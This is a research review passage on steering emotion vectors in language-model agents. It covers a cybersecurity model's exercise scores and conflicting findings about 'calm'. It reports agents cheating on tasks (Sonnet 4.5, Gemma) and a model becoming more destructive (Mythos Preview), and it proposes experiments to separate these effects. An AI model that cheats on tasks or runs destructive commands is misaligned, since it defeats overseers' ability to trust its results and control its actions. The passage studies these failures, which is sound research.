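In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago (2026) steered a small cybersecurity model while it worked through 171 guided exercises. They ran all the exercises ten times in most of the main conditions. Calm raised the share of exercises solved by 2.1 percentage points, desperation by 2.0 and serenity by 1.6, but the 95% intervals for all three included zero. The vectors for calm and desperation point in partly opposite directions, so their similar results are hard to attribute to either emotion.

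Subtracting calm had a much larger effect than adding it. At one layer, subtracting it lowered the model's score by 11.2 points, or 71% of its unsteered score. Adding twice as much calm at that layer also brought the score below the unsteered level. The wrong emotion, or too much of the right one, can therefore lower an agent's score far more than the best setting raises it.

Calm did not clearly help the model stop repeating itself. The unsteered model reissued a failed command word for word 11.7% of the time, compared with 11.5% to 15.0% for the steered versions. Steering away from grief changed the search more. The model solved about one more of the exercises it usually failed, but nearly five fewer of those it could usually solve. That would make an agent with one attempt worse overall, but it could be useful for an extra attempt after the usual approach has failed.

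Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues got their best result, a gain of 4.2 points (95% interval excluding zero), by choosing among calm, serenity and desperation at every step according to the type of exercise. However, they had picked the emotion for each type from earlier results on the same exercises, so the gain may not carry over to new ones. The gain was also not clearly larger than the gain from constant calm.

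The model ran with extended thinking turned off, which may be why calm did not hurt it. If pleasant states do harm mainly by making a model think less, they would do less harm to a model that was already thinking less.

### Why studies disagree about calm

Adding peaceful and relaxed vectors made Mythos Preview more destructive, while subtracting a calm vector made Sonnet 4.5 cheat more. These results do not strictly contradict each other, because the Sonnet result does not prove that adding calm would improve a model's behavior. The cybersecurity results show that subtracting a vector can do far more harm than adding it does good.

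The task probably explains part of the disagreement. In the Gemma experiment, adding calm and confidence raised cheating from 26% to 44% in one scenario and lowered it from 46% to 8% in another, with the same model and vectors. The judges were unreliable, but the contrast is too large to dismiss easily. Calm could also be harmful when an agent is about to run a command it should double-check, but useful after a long series of failures, when the danger is that the agent will try anything.

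The task cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because those for desperation also differ. In the Gemma experiment, the calm vector was the difference between calm and desperate stories, so subtracting it also pushed the model towards desperation. Subtracting it alone barely changed cheating in the first scenario (from 26% to 28%) and lowered it in the second (from 46% to 24%), whereas adding desperation increased cheating in Sonnet 4.5. The two models differ greatly in size and training, and the researchers built their vectors differently, so either difference could explain this.

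"Calm" may also combine two opposing influences. In Sun and colleagues' agent, higher valence (pleasantness) went with less replanning, but lower arousal went with more. A calm vector would then make an agent check less if it consisted mostly of pleasantness, and more if it consisted mostly of low arousal. The mix in story-based vectors can vary with the emotions used for comparison.

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could give one model both kinds of task, one where a destructive command is available immediately and one where a shortcut appears only after repeated failure. They would steer valence and arousal separately, with and without thinking, and include harmless versions of each task. If steering valence increased destructive commands only when the model was free to skip thinking, valence would probably be acting through its effect on deliberation. If the same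 vector reduced cheating after failure, the difference between the tasks would mainly explain the disagreement about calm.
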